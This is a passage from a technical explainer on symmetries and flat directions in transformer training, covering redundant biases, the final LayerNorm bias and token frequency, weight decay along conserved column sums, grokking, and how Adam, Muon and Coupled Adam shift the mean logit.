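
The second version learns faster here but is also more likely to overshoot. Doubling the learning rate takes its prediction to 0.56, well past the target of 2, while the first version's prediction reaches 3.44.

The general rule is easiest to derive for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Write c = b₂ + Wb₁ for the combined bias. By the product rule,

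dc/dt = db₂/dt + W(db₁/dt) + (dW/dt)b₁

Substituting the three gradients gives

dc/dt = −[(1 + |b₁|²)I + WWᵀ]ḡ − Mb₁

A layer with only one bias would have dc/dt = −ḡ. The term WWᵀ appears because b₁ moves, and the terms |b₁|² and Mb₁ appear because W moves. In the example, the formula gives rates of −4 and −28 for the two starting points. Multiplied by the learning rate of 0.05, these rates predict changes of −0.2 and −1.4 in the combined bias, close to the actual −0.19 and −1.36.

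A redundant bias affects training even if it starts at zero, because the combined bias moves at the rate −(I + WWᵀ)ḡ. If W has a singular value of 3 along some output direction, the combined bias moves 1 + 3² = 10 times as fast along that direction as it would with b₂ alone.

If W is frozen, b₁ − Wᵀb₂ stays constant during gradient flow, because the rate of change of b₁ is always Wᵀ times that of b₂. When W is also trained, this quantity generally changes.

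For the value bias, W in these formulas is the attention output matrix. LayerNorm's β also couples the matrices that multiply it, because its gradient is the sum of their contributions. An error in the values can therefore change β and shift the queries. The exact rates apply to plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, and weight decay also affects how much of the combined value comes from each bias.

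### The final LayerNorm bias and token frequency

GPT-2 has no output bias, so no other bias can absorb the β of its final LayerNorm. (Its unembedding matrix can't compensate either, because weight tying would change the input embeddings too.) If E is the matrix of token embeddings, the logits are

E(γ ⊙ n + β) = E(γ ⊙ n) + Eβ

The logit of token t includes the constant eₜ · β at every prediction. This works like an output bias, except that the 768 entries of β determine the offsets for all 50,257 tokens.

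Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that these offsets favour common tokens. They ran 5,000 sequences of web text through GPT-2 and BERT and averaged the predicted probabilities. Then they measured the KL divergence between this average and the token frequencies in the training text. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers repeated the measurement after removing individual biases:

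| Model | Original | Without final β | Without output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | none in model |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | none in model |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | none in model |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | none in model |
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Removing β made common tokens less probable and rare tokens more probable. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between eₜ · β and token frequency was 0.78. Fine-tuning the model on abstracts of machine-learning papers raised the correlation with token frequencies in those abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with the original frequencies fell only to 0.73.

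The effect is much weaker in the two largest models, where the rest of the network must already produce most of the frequency pattern. Removing β raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. Multiplying β by 0.7 in GPT-2 XL made generated text slightly more varied and raised a score for similarity to human writing from 0.90 to 0.92, with almost no increase in perplexity. These gains appeared only when sampling excluded unlikely tokens.

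BERT's results are more surprising because it has an output bias with a separate entry for every token. Adding Eβ to that bias and setting β to zero would leave every prediction unchanged. The experiment therefore shows where training stored the frequency information, but a model that computes the same function could store all of it in the output bias.

The gradient-flow formula may explain this. With W = E and b₁ = β, the output bias contributes I and β contributes EEᵀ to the initial rate of change of the combined bias. If the embeddings of common tokens have a large shared component, E has a large singular value along the corresponding pattern of logits. If that singular value were 3, β would account for nine-tenths of the initial change along that pattern. The formula is only a rough guide to BERT, because BERT was trained with Adam and its embeddings also changed during training.

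### What weight tying does to the output-layer symmetry

In an untied model of width d, adding the same vector a to every row of the unembedding gives d flat directions. In a tied model, this also adds a to every input embedding, so the symmetry holds only if something cancels the change at the input.

With a learned position table, subtracting a from every position vector restores the original residual stream for any a. The logits still shift by a · h, which the softmax ignores. All d directions therefore remain symmetries, and they are pure translations. Without tying, the model would have 2d such directions, d from the unembedding and d from exchanging constants between the token and position tables.

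With rotary embeddings there is no position table, and a remains in the stream. LayerNorm removes it only if a is a multiple of the all-ones vector, which leaves one direction. RMSNorm removes no direction, so none survives. For models of width 768 without an output bias, the counts are:

| Position information | Normalization | Untied | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | LayerNorm or RMSNorm | 768 | 768 |
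| Rotary | LayerNorm | 768 | 1 |
| Rotary | RMSNorm | 768 | 0 |

An output bias would add one direction to every count, because adding a constant to all its entries shifts every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. GPT-2 small belongs in the first row. Each of its 1,024 position vectors can also shift independently along the all-ones vector, so its embedding tables have 768 + 1,024 = 1,792 flat directions. Google's Gemma models, which combine weight tying, rotary embeddings and RMSNorm, belong in the last row.

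The single direction in the second row assumes that the final LayerNorm has learned gains and biases. Without them, each token has its own flat direction, because the entries of the final hidden state always sum to zero. Adding a multiple of the all-ones vector to one token's embedding then changes neither the normalized input nor that token's logit.

### Quality without biases

Removing an absorbable bias doesn't limit what a model can compute, but the gradient-flow formula shows that it can change how the model learns. Large models often also omit biases that no other layer can absorb. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama and Gemma among the models without bias terms, and cites a report from the developers of Google's PaLM model that removing biases made training more stable.

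Djolonga and colleagues removed the query, key and value biases from ViT-22B, along with LayerNorm's bias and mean subtraction. This improved hardware utilization by 3% without reducing quality. They kept the biases in the MLP layers because those improved quality and did not slow the model down. The first MLP bias comes before a nonlinearity, so a later bias could not have replaced it. But redundancy doesn't fully explain which biases could be removed without reducing quality, because the query bias isn't redundant and the model did as well without it.

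A value bias can be useful in a model that has no output bias to absorb it. *BEFT* (2025) added biases to the attention layers of LLaMA-2-7B and fine-tuned them on small datasets. Training only the value biases worked better than training only the query or key biases, and the results were similar for GPT-J-6B. GPT-J has the same parallel layout as ViT-22B, so training its MLP output biases instead could have supplied the same constants.

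Experiments that add several biases at once can't isolate the effect of a redundant one. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) adds query and value biases to a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, drawing new random values for them for each training batch. In the better of two runs per setting, the biases lowered the validation loss from 3.93 to 3.35 with an experimental energy-conserving optimizer but raised it from 3.38 to 3.53 with AdamW. The query bias changes the attention pattern, and redrawing the biases adds noise, so either could account for these differences.

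## What gradient descent and weight decay do along flat directions

Gradient descent never moves the parameters along a translation symmetry, so their component in that direction keeps its initial value. Weight decay shrinks the component at a rate that does not depend on the data. Together, these two facts determine where plain gradient descent leaves a network on each of its flat lines. (Adam behaves differently.)

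### A sum that gradient descent conserves

Let v be a translation symmetry that comes from the architecture, and let gₙ be the gradient of the random batch at step n. One step of gradient descent gives

θₙ₊₁ · v = θₙ · v − ηgₙ · v = θₙ · v

because gₙ · v = 0 for every batch. The dot product θ · v therefore stays the same, however large the learning rate and however noisy the batches. In an output layer, v can have entries of 1 for one column of W and 0 elsewhere, which makes θ · v the sum of that column. Every column sum of an untied output matrix keeps its initial value throughout training, and so does the sum of the output biases.

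For example, suppose the output matrix has 50,257 rows and its entries start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. A typical column sum is then about 0.02 × √50,257 ≈ 4.5 in magnitude, so a typical entry of the average row w̄ is only about 0.00009 in magnitude. Gradient descent leaves w̄ fixed throughout training, so the mean logit w̄ · h can change only when the hidden state h changes.

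Momentum also preserves the sum, because it replaces the gradient with a weighted combination of past gradients, all of which are orthogonal to v. Scaling down the whole gradient when it is too long preserves the sum too, but clipping each entry separately can change it.

Kunin and colleagues compare this result to Noether's theorem in physics, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. For most continuous symmetries of a network, the conservation is exact only in gradient flow. For example, if multiplying a weight vector θ by a positive number doesn't change the loss, the gradient g is orthogonal to θ. Each finite step then lengthens the vector, because |θ − ηg|² = |θ|² + η²|g|². For translations, the conservation is also exact with finite steps, because the conserved quantity is linear in the parameters.

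Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derive a general bound on this kind of error. If h is conserved in gradient flow, its expected change after k steps of stochastic gradient descent is at most

(C_h C_L / 2) Σ ηᵢ²

where the sum runs over the k learning rates, C_h bounds the second derivatives of h and C_L bounds the average squared length of the gradient. A column sum has no second derivative, so C_h and the bound are both zero. The paper also proves that a softmax layer with m inputs and no bias has exactly m independent quantities that are conserved for every dataset. The column sums are therefore the complete list, apart from functions of them.

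### How fast weight decay shrinks the sum

With weight decay of strength λ, each step becomes

θₙ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₙ − ηgₙ

Taking the dot product with v removes the gradient again, which leaves

θₙ · v = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ θ₀ · v ≈ e^(−λt) θ₀ · v, where t = ηn

The fraction of the sum that remains depends only on the learning rate η, the weight decay strength λ and the number of steps. The sum halves about every 0.69/(ηλ) steps. If the learning rate changes during training, the fraction depends on λ and the total of the learning rates over all steps so far, so the sum barely changes in the final stage of a schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero.

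Other conserved quantities change in a similar way under weight decay. Marcotte and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that every quantity conserved under constant weight decay has the form H(e^(λt)θ), where H is conserved without weight decay. For a column sum, e^(λt) times the sum is therefore constant. Quantities that are quadratic in the weights stay constant when multiplied by e^(2λt), so they shrink as e^(−2λt).

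### The test on VGG-16

Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on an 18-million-parameter version of VGG-16, an image classifier. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256. They used weight decay of 0, 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and recorded the column sums of the last layer. The sums followed smooth exponential curves that matched the predictions almost perfectly. The predictions don't use the training data, so one could draw the curves before training starts.

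One epoch takes about 391 steps, so the whole run takes about 39,100. The formula gives these results:

| Weight decay λ | Share of the initial sum left after 100 epochs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 68% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 14% |
| 10⁻³ | 2% |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.0000003% |

Weight decay therefore centres the output weights only if training lasts long enough. At λ = 10⁻⁴, about two-thirds of each random initial sum remains at the end of training.

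The paper undercounts these sums. It lists 201 translation symmetries, one for each class plus one for the bias, but the conserved quantities are column sums, and the layer's weight matrix has one column per input. The network's total of 18,067,464 parameters implies that its last layer has 1,024 inputs, which gives 1,025 translation symmetries, including the one for the bias.

### Momentum and oscillation

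Momentum changes the rate of decay if the optimizer adds the decay term λθ to the gradient, as in L2 regularization. The decay term then accumulates in the momentum along with the gradients. For a momentum coefficient β, a column sum s follows

sₙ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)sₙ − βsₙ₋₁

This is a discrete version of a mass on a spring with friction. Weight decay acts as the spring, pulling the sum towards zero, and a larger β means less friction. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) shows that the sum decays without oscillating if ηλ < (1 − √β)². When ηλ is far below this threshold, the sum decays at a rate of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step. For β = 0.9, this is ten times the rate without momentum.

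Kunin and colleagues observed the oscillation in VGG-16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold for λ is about 0.026 at β = 0.9 and 0.00025 at β = 0.99. As their own formula predicted, the column sums decayed smoothly at β = 0 and β = 0.9 but swung back and forth across zero at β = 0.99. (The paper gives inconsistent settings for this test. One caption has λ = 5 × 10⁻³ and batches of 256, while the list of hyperparameters has λ of at most 10⁻³ and batches of 128. The threshold predicts oscillation at β = 0.99 for λ = 5 × 10⁻³ and also for the two largest values in the list.)

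At λ = 5 × 10⁻³ and β = 0.99, a sum that starts at 1 reaches about −0.49 after 143 steps under the recurrence. One full oscillation takes about 288 steps and reduces the amplitude to 24% of its starting value. This oscillation does not affect the network's predictions.

The oscillation disappears with decoupled weight decay, in which the optimizer shrinks the parameters directly instead of adding λθ to the gradient. If the momentum starts at zero, the sum is then multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, whatever the value of β. In a linear model that Kim trained with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, the measured decay rate was 0.00208 per step with L2 regularization and 0.00010 with decoupled decay. The same λ can therefore produce rates that differ by a factor of about 20.

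### The correction for finite steps

The exponential e^(−λt) is slightly too slow for steps of finite size. The exact rate of decay per step, without momentum, is

−log(1 − ηλ) = ηλ + (ηλ)²/2 + (ηλ)³/3 + …

Gradient flow gives only the first term. Miyagawa (2022), in *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks*, obtains the second term from a general correction that makes a differential equation follow gradient descent more closely. The experiment used a small network with three linear layers, trained on all 60,000 MNIST digit images at every step in 64-bit arithmetic. These are three of the six settings:

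| η | λ | Gradient flow | With correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 1.0005 × 10⁻³ | 1.00050035 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00005 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00005002 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.000005 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00000498 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first row, the exact logarithm is 1.00050033 × 10⁻³, which is even closer to the measurement. The correction has almost no practical effect for translations. In the VGG-16 run with λ = 10⁻⁴, it would change the remaining sum by about two parts in a million.

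The same kind of correction matters much more when the loss does not depend on the length of a weight vector. Under gradient flow with weight decay, the length shrinks to zero. Miyagawa's corrected equation includes the outward push from finite steps, so the length can settle at a positive value, as it does in real training.

### The point nearest the origin

On each flat line, weight decay moves the parameters towards the point closest to the origin. The squared distance |θ + αv|² is smallest when α = −θ · v/|v|², and at that point the component along v is zero. This component is also zero at any minimum of the loss plus the L2 penalty (λ/2)|θ|². The total gradient, ∇L + λθ, is zero there, and since ∇L · v = 0 along a flat direction, taking the dot product with v gives λθ · v = 0.

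What this means for the weights depends on the symmetry:

- In an untied output layer, every column of the matrix sums to zero, as do the biases.
- In a writing matrix whose output passes through LayerNorm, every column also sums to zero. These are the centred weights that the conversion to RMSNorm computes in one step.
- A key bias that cancels in the softmax becomes zero.
- If a model adds learned position vectors to its token embeddings, the sum of all the token embeddings equals the sum of all the position vectors.

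The last condition divides a shared constant very unevenly. GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings and 1,024 position vectors, so the average position vector would be about 49 times the average token embedding. It would hold about 98% of the constant that the two tables jointly add to the residual stream. Storing the constant in the position table adds less to the weight-decay penalty because the constant is repeated in far fewer rows.

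Subtracting (θ · v/|v|²)v reaches the nearest point immediately, without waiting for weight decay. Zhao and colleagues describe a related method, by Bamler and Mandt, for models in which a penalty breaks a symmetry only slightly. When ordinary training slows down, the method optimizes along the symmetry directions alone. Zhao and colleagues also survey "teleportation" methods, some of which speed up training by jumping to a point with the same loss and a larger gradient. These jumps don't help along a translation symmetry, because the gradient is the same at every point along it.

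### L1 penalties choose a median

An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the parameters, selects a different point on the line. If none of the softmax coefficients β₁, …, βₙ in a column is zero, adding a small number a to each changes Σ|βᵣ| by a(P − N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative coefficients. Along the line, the penalty is therefore smallest when zero is a median of the coefficients, whereas an L2 penalty is smallest when their mean is zero.

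The coefficients (3, 1, 0) show the difference:

| Coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 10 |
| Median subtracted: (2, 0, −1) | 3 | 5 |
| Mean subtracted: (5/3, −1/3, −4/3) | about 3.33 | about 4.67 |

All three rows give the same probabilities. Class 2 has a coefficient of zero in the second row but not in the third because of the choice of penalty.

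With an even number of classes, an L1 penalty may not determine a unique constant. For (4, 3, 1, 0), subtracting any number between 1 and 3 gives values whose absolute values sum to 6. If the objective includes both L1 and L2 penalties, the best constant to subtract is the mean if the mean is also a median, and otherwise lies between the mean and the nearest median.

### How weight decay divides a redundant bias

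Weight decay also determines how the two biases in W(x + b₁) + b₂ share their combined value, c = b₂ + Wb₁. For the scalar case with W = 2 and c = 5, these are three of the possible divisions:

| b₁ | b₂ | b₂ + 2b₁ | b₁² + b₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last division has the smallest penalty. Each unit of b₁ contributes 2 to the total and each unit of b₂ contributes 1, so the penalty is lowest when b₁ is twice b₂.

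The general rule comes from setting the gradient of the penalized loss to zero. If ḡ is the average gradient with respect to the layer's output, the conditions for the two biases are

ḡ + λb₂ = 0 and Wᵀḡ + λb₁ = 0

Together they give b₁ = Wᵀb₂. Along an output direction where W has singular value s, the earlier bias b₁ therefore contributes a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of the combined value, which is 80% when s = 2, as in the example, and about 1% when s = 0.1.

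The rule applies to a value bias and the attention output bias. It also applies to LayerNorm's β and the next layer's bias if only that layer receives the LayerNorm output. Different decay rates change how the offset is split between the two biases. The scalar example ends at (b₁, b₂) = (2.5, 0) if weight decay applies only to b₂, and at (0, 5) if it applies only to b₁. The size of a redundant bias in a trained model may therefore depend more on the optimizer's settings than on what the layer computes.

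### Parameters exempt from weight decay

Many training recipes apply weight decay to weight matrices but not to biases or normalization parameters, and some also exempt embeddings. If a translation symmetry involves only exempt parameters, plain gradient descent never changes their component along the symmetry direction.

If biases are exempt from weight decay, 46,080 of the 46,104 flat directions in GPT-2 small's writing layers still decay, because they come from matrix columns. The other 24 are bias directions and are exempt, as are all 9,216 of the model's redundant key-bias parameters. The exemption makes no difference to the key biases if they start at zero, because gradient descent leaves them there. If a software library starts them at random values, they keep those values to the end of training.

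Exempting both embedding tables from weight decay likewise preserves the initial difference between the sum of the token embeddings and the sum of the position vectors. If only the position table is exempt, weight decay drives the sum of the token embeddings towards zero, leaving the whole shared constant in the position vectors.

### Bias symmetries that conserve nothing

The biases in W(x + b₁) + b₂ have no simple conserved sum when W is trainable, because their flat direction turns as W changes. Weight decay shrinks b₁ − Wᵀb₂, the quantity that gradient flow conserves when W is frozen, by the factor e^(−λt). When W is trained without weight decay, the product rule gives

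d(b₁ − Wᵀb₂)/dt = (∂L/∂W)ᵀb₂

The right-hand side depends on the data and generally isn't zero. Kunin and colleagues' general theorem has a condition that rules out such a term. Translations and the multiplicative symmetries they study satisfy the condition, but this bias symmetry does not.

A more complicated function of the parameters might still be conserved. Marcotte and colleagues give a method for counting all the independent conserved quantities. At each setting of the parameters, the method collects every direction in which the gradient could point for some dataset. It then adds any new directions that the parameters can reach by combining moves along the first set. These new directions come from Lie brackets of the gradient fields. If all these directions together span k of the D dimensions of parameter space, there are locally D − k independent conserved quantities.

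The scalar layer w(x + b₁) + b₂ has three parameters, (w, b₁, b₂). The gradient of its output is (x + b₁, w, 1), so different inputs x generate the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, w, 1). Because the second direction depends on w, combining moves along the two also produces (0, 1, 0). The three directions span the whole space, so there are 3 − 3 = 0 conserved quantities, rather than the one that the first two directions alone would suggest.

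For example, suppose w = 1 and both biases start at 0. The gradient can move the biases only along (1, 1), so suppose they go to (2, 2). Training on other data then raises w to 2, so the biases can now move only along (2, 1). They move by (−4, −2) to (−2, 0). When w returns to 1, b₁ − b₂ is −2, although it started at 0 and the biases always moved in a direction the gradient allowed.

A quantity can be conserved even when the flat direction depends on the weights. For an attention head without biases, Marcotte and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ, even though the underlying symmetry multiplies the weights. For redundant biases with a trainable W, however, no formula based only on the initial values can predict how training divides the combined constant between them. If both biases have equal weight decay, b₁ = Wᵀb₂ still holds wherever training converges.

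### Grokking as slow decay along flat directions

Some networks fit their training data quickly but perform well on new data only much later, which is called grokking. Kim proposes that the delay can come from slow weight decay along translation symmetries of the training loss. The theory is exact for models whose output is linear in the parameters, trained with squared error, momentum and L2 regularization on the full dataset.

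When such a model has more parameters than training examples, many directions leave every training prediction unchanged. The loss is constant along them, so weight decay is the only force that acts on the parameters there. These directions fall into two groups. Some change the model's predictions on new inputs, and Kim calls the space they span the grokking subspace. The others don't change any prediction. The components in both groups shrink at the same slow rate, but only decay in the grokking subspace can change the test loss. With a small λ, the time needed to shrink this part from size A to size ε is about

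((1 − β)/(ηλ)) log(A/ε) steps

Shifts along the symmetry directions of the softmax, LayerNorm and redundant biases never affect predictions. Decay along these directions therefore can't cause grokking, even though it follows the same equation.

Kim checked the theory on a linear model with 60 parameters and eight training examples. Eight directions affected the training predictions, 12 formed the grokking subspace and 40 had no effect on any prediction. The training loss reached its minimum within a few hundred steps, while the test loss kept falling for thousands. In a separate test, multiplying the component in the grokking subspace by a constant left the training predictions unchanged and delayed or advanced the decay by the predicted number of steps.

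The evidence from a nonlinear network is more mixed. Kim trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 17, using 158 of the 289 possible pairs for training. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps, but test accuracy took about 10,500 steps to pass 90%. Kim then tried 27 combinations of learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the available time, the number of steps needed was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01.

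This proportionality supports the importance of weight decay, but earlier theories also predicted a delay proportional to 1/λ. A more specific test was less successful. Kim identified the flat directions at step 2,000 and tracked the parameters' component in the part of them that affected predictions on unseen pairs. This component shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell. Kim attributes the mismatch to the network learning new features, which rotates the flat directions during training. In a nonlinear network, these directions are only approximately flat and depend on the current parameters, so they aren't strictly translation symmetries. The experiments used a single random seed, and the theory doesn't cover grokking without weight decay or explain why test accuracy often rises abruptly.

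## How Adam moves the mean logit, and what keeps it in place

Gradient descent conserves the column sums of an untied unembedding matrix. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, usually changes them, because it gives every weight its own step size and so the steps in a column rarely add to zero, even though the gradients do. The average row of the matrix therefore drifts during training, and the mean logit drifts with it. This drift doesn't affect cross-entropy in exact arithmetic, but it can make a training run fail in a low-precision format.

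### Why Adam's steps don't add to zero

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Common choices for language models are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

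Within one column of the unembedding matrix, the values of m̂ add to zero, because each is the same weighted combination of past gradients. But Adam divides each by its own √v̂, so the column sum changes at each step by

−η Σᵢ m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε)

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this is generally nonzero unless every token has the same v̂.

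For example, take a language with three tokens that make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the text. The hidden state has a single entry, equal to 1, and an untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/3. The gradient for a token's weight is then −2/3 when that token is correct and 1/3 otherwise. Replacing m̂ and v̂ with their long-run averages gives these steps, in units of the learning rate:

| Token's share of text | Average gradient | Root mean square gradient | Gradient descent step | Adam step |
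|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.467 | 0.615 | +0.467 | +0.759 |
| 15% | 0.183 | 0.401 | −0.183 | −0.457 |
| 5% | 0.283 | 0.357 | −0.283 | −0.793 |
| Sum | 0 | | 0 | −0.49 |

The rarest token has the smallest root mean square gradient, so Adam enlarges that token's step the most. The column sum falls by 0.49η per step, and the mean logit falls by a third of that.

Token frequencies differ far more in a real vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v̂ during training and found it roughly proportional to a token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam's step for it is therefore about 100 times larger for the same average gradient.

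Long gaps between appearances add to the imbalance. While a token is absent, its gradient in the single-entry example is the small positive probability that the model gives it. After enough steps, m̂ and √v̂ both approach that probability, so the step approaches −η even when the gradient is small, as long as it is well above ε. When the token appears, its large negative gradient enters both averages. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, that one appearance raises the weight by only about 5.8η in total. If a token with a probability of 10⁻⁴ stays absent for 1,000 steps, its weight falls by roughly 700η.

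Weight decay limits the drift but doesn't centre the matrix. AdamW, the version of Adam with decoupled weight decay, changes a column sum s as follows:

s ← (1 − ηλ)s − ηD, where D = Σᵢ m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε)

If D stayed constant, s would settle at −D/λ instead of zero. With D = 0.49 and λ = 0.1, it would settle at −4.9.

### Key biases and writing matrices

Unlike a column of the unembedding matrix, a key bias that cancels in the softmax has a gradient that is exactly zero in every entry. Adam's step is then 0/(0 + ε) = 0, so only weight decay and rounding errors can move the bias.

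Adam can greatly enlarge those rounding errors. A constant false gradient of 10⁻⁷ would produce a step of about 0.91η, compared with 10⁻⁷η under gradient descent. One of 10⁻¹⁰, well below ε, would produce a step of only 0.01η. Rounding errors often change sign, so they are more likely to make a key bias wander than to push it in one direction.

In the writing matrices that feed into LayerNorm, as in the unembedding matrix, the gradients in each column add to zero without being zero individually, so Adam can change the column sums. This drift doesn't affect the model's output, but it is one possible source of the large all-ones component that Gupta and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, Adam can move the parameters along all 46,104 flat directions of the writing layers, but it doesn't move them along the 9,216 key-bias directions.

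### Muon preserves the sums

Muon, a newer optimizer, computes the step for a whole weight matrix at once. It finds the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix, M = UΣVᵀ, and steps along −UVᵀ. This keeps the singular vectors of M and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1 (Lau and Su, 2026, *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*).

If every column of M sums to zero, then **1**ᵀUΣVᵀ = 0. Multiplying on the right by VΣ⁻¹ gives **1**ᵀU = 0, and therefore

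**1**ᵀUVᵀ = 0

So every column of the step sums to zero too. M meets the condition because it is a weighted combination of past gradients. In the version of Muon that *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) uses, the only other change to the weights is decoupled weight decay, so their column sums shrink exactly as they do under gradient descent with weight decay.

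The proof requires a decomposition that leaves out zero singular values. Real implementations instead approximate UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz steps. These steps multiply M by polynomials in MᵀM, so they also preserve zero column sums in exact arithmetic. But they enlarge small singular values, so they could also enlarge a small rounding error along the all-ones vector.

Muon usually doesn't keep the mean logit in place, because standard implementations leave the embeddings and the unembedding matrix to AdamW. *MuonIO* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces AdamW on those matrices with a rule that needs fewer computing resources and divides each token's row of momentum by the row's length. This rule doesn't conserve the sum either, since its steps in the three-token example would be proportional to +1, −1 and −1. The paper acknowledges that its analysis ignores the softmax's invariance to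 a common shift. Even so, the rule lowered a billion-parameter model's average perplexity from 14.53 to 14.37, so an update can train a model well without preserving the sum.

Lau and Su instead remove the common shift from each update to the unembedding matrix. In a model similar to Gemma 3 1B, this reduced how much the logits had grown by the end of training. They apply the same correction to mixture-of-experts routers, which have the same symmetry.

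### Coupled Adam and the "common enemy" explanation

Researchers noticed the drift in embeddings before they traced it to Adam. The token embeddings of trained language models tend to cluster away from the origin, and Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is mostly a shift of their mean. They attributed the shift to a "common enemy" effect. At each prediction, the gradient pulls the correct token's vector towards the hidden state and pushes every other token's vector away from it. Each token is incorrect at most predictions, so nearly all the vectors seem to move the same way.

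Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found this explanation incomplete because it leaves out the sizes of the pushes. Each incorrect token's logit is pushed down in proportion to the token's probability, and these pushes add up to exactly the upward push on the correct token's logit. For the logits (2, 1, 0) used earlier, gradient descent raises the correct token's logit at a rate of 0.335 and lowers the other two at rates of 0.245 and 0.090. The mean moves only because Adam rescales these changes by different amounts.

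The proposed remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's v̂ with the average over the vocabulary, separately for each embedding entry. In the three-token example, the common scale is 0.471 and the steps become +0.990, −0.389 and −0.601, which add to zero.

They tested the method on GPT-2-style models with weight tying, using three random seeds for each setting. To measure the shift, they divided the length of the mean embedding by the average length of the embeddings. After 20 billion tokens of training, the results were as follows:

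| Parameters | Shift, Adam | Shift, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 355 million | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| 760 million | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |

Under standard Adam, the shift in the smallest model grew from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.75 after 10 billion and 0.82 after 20 billion. Training the embeddings by gradient descent with momentum also kept the shift small, at 0.02, but the loss was 3.00, slightly higher than with Coupled Adam.

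The lower losses don't show that the shift itself was harmful, because Coupled Adam also makes rare tokens learn more slowly relative to common ones, which could affect the loss by itself. With weight tying, a shift of the embeddings also changes the model's input. The benefit was less clear in larger models, each trained once. With 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, Coupled Adam gave a loss of 2.448 and standard Adam gave 2.433. With four times as much data, the losses were almost equal, at 2.277 for Coupled Adam and 2.278 for standard Adam.

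Coupled Adam did not completely remove the shift in the largest test, which used 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. The ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.41 for standard Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, though they did not test this. This is plausible because the gradients that reach the embeddings through the model's input need not add to zero. The large models also used rotary embeddings, and in such models weight tying removes nearly all the flat directions of the output layer.

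### Mean logits in pretrained models

The mean logit equals w̄ · h, where w̄ is the average row of the unembedding matrix and h is the final hidden state. A long average row therefore produces a large shift only if it points partly along the hidden states. Kim's study of z-loss measured the size of the mean logit, ignoring its sign, on Wikipedia text. The 99th percentiles varied enormously:

| Model | 99th percentile of mean logit's size | Perplexity |
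|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 99.9 | 65.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 263.9 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 273.9 | 29.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 | 25.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 756.7 | 41.68 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 | 24.81 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 17.42 |

Centring the unembedding matrix brought all these percentiles below 0.005 and left every perplexity unchanged to two decimal places. A mean logit in the hundreds therefore did not affect how well these models predicted text. The largest models in the table have small shifts, but seven models are too few to establish a trend with size, and GPT-2 Medium has a slightly larger shift than GPT-2 small.

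### How a shift causes rounding errors

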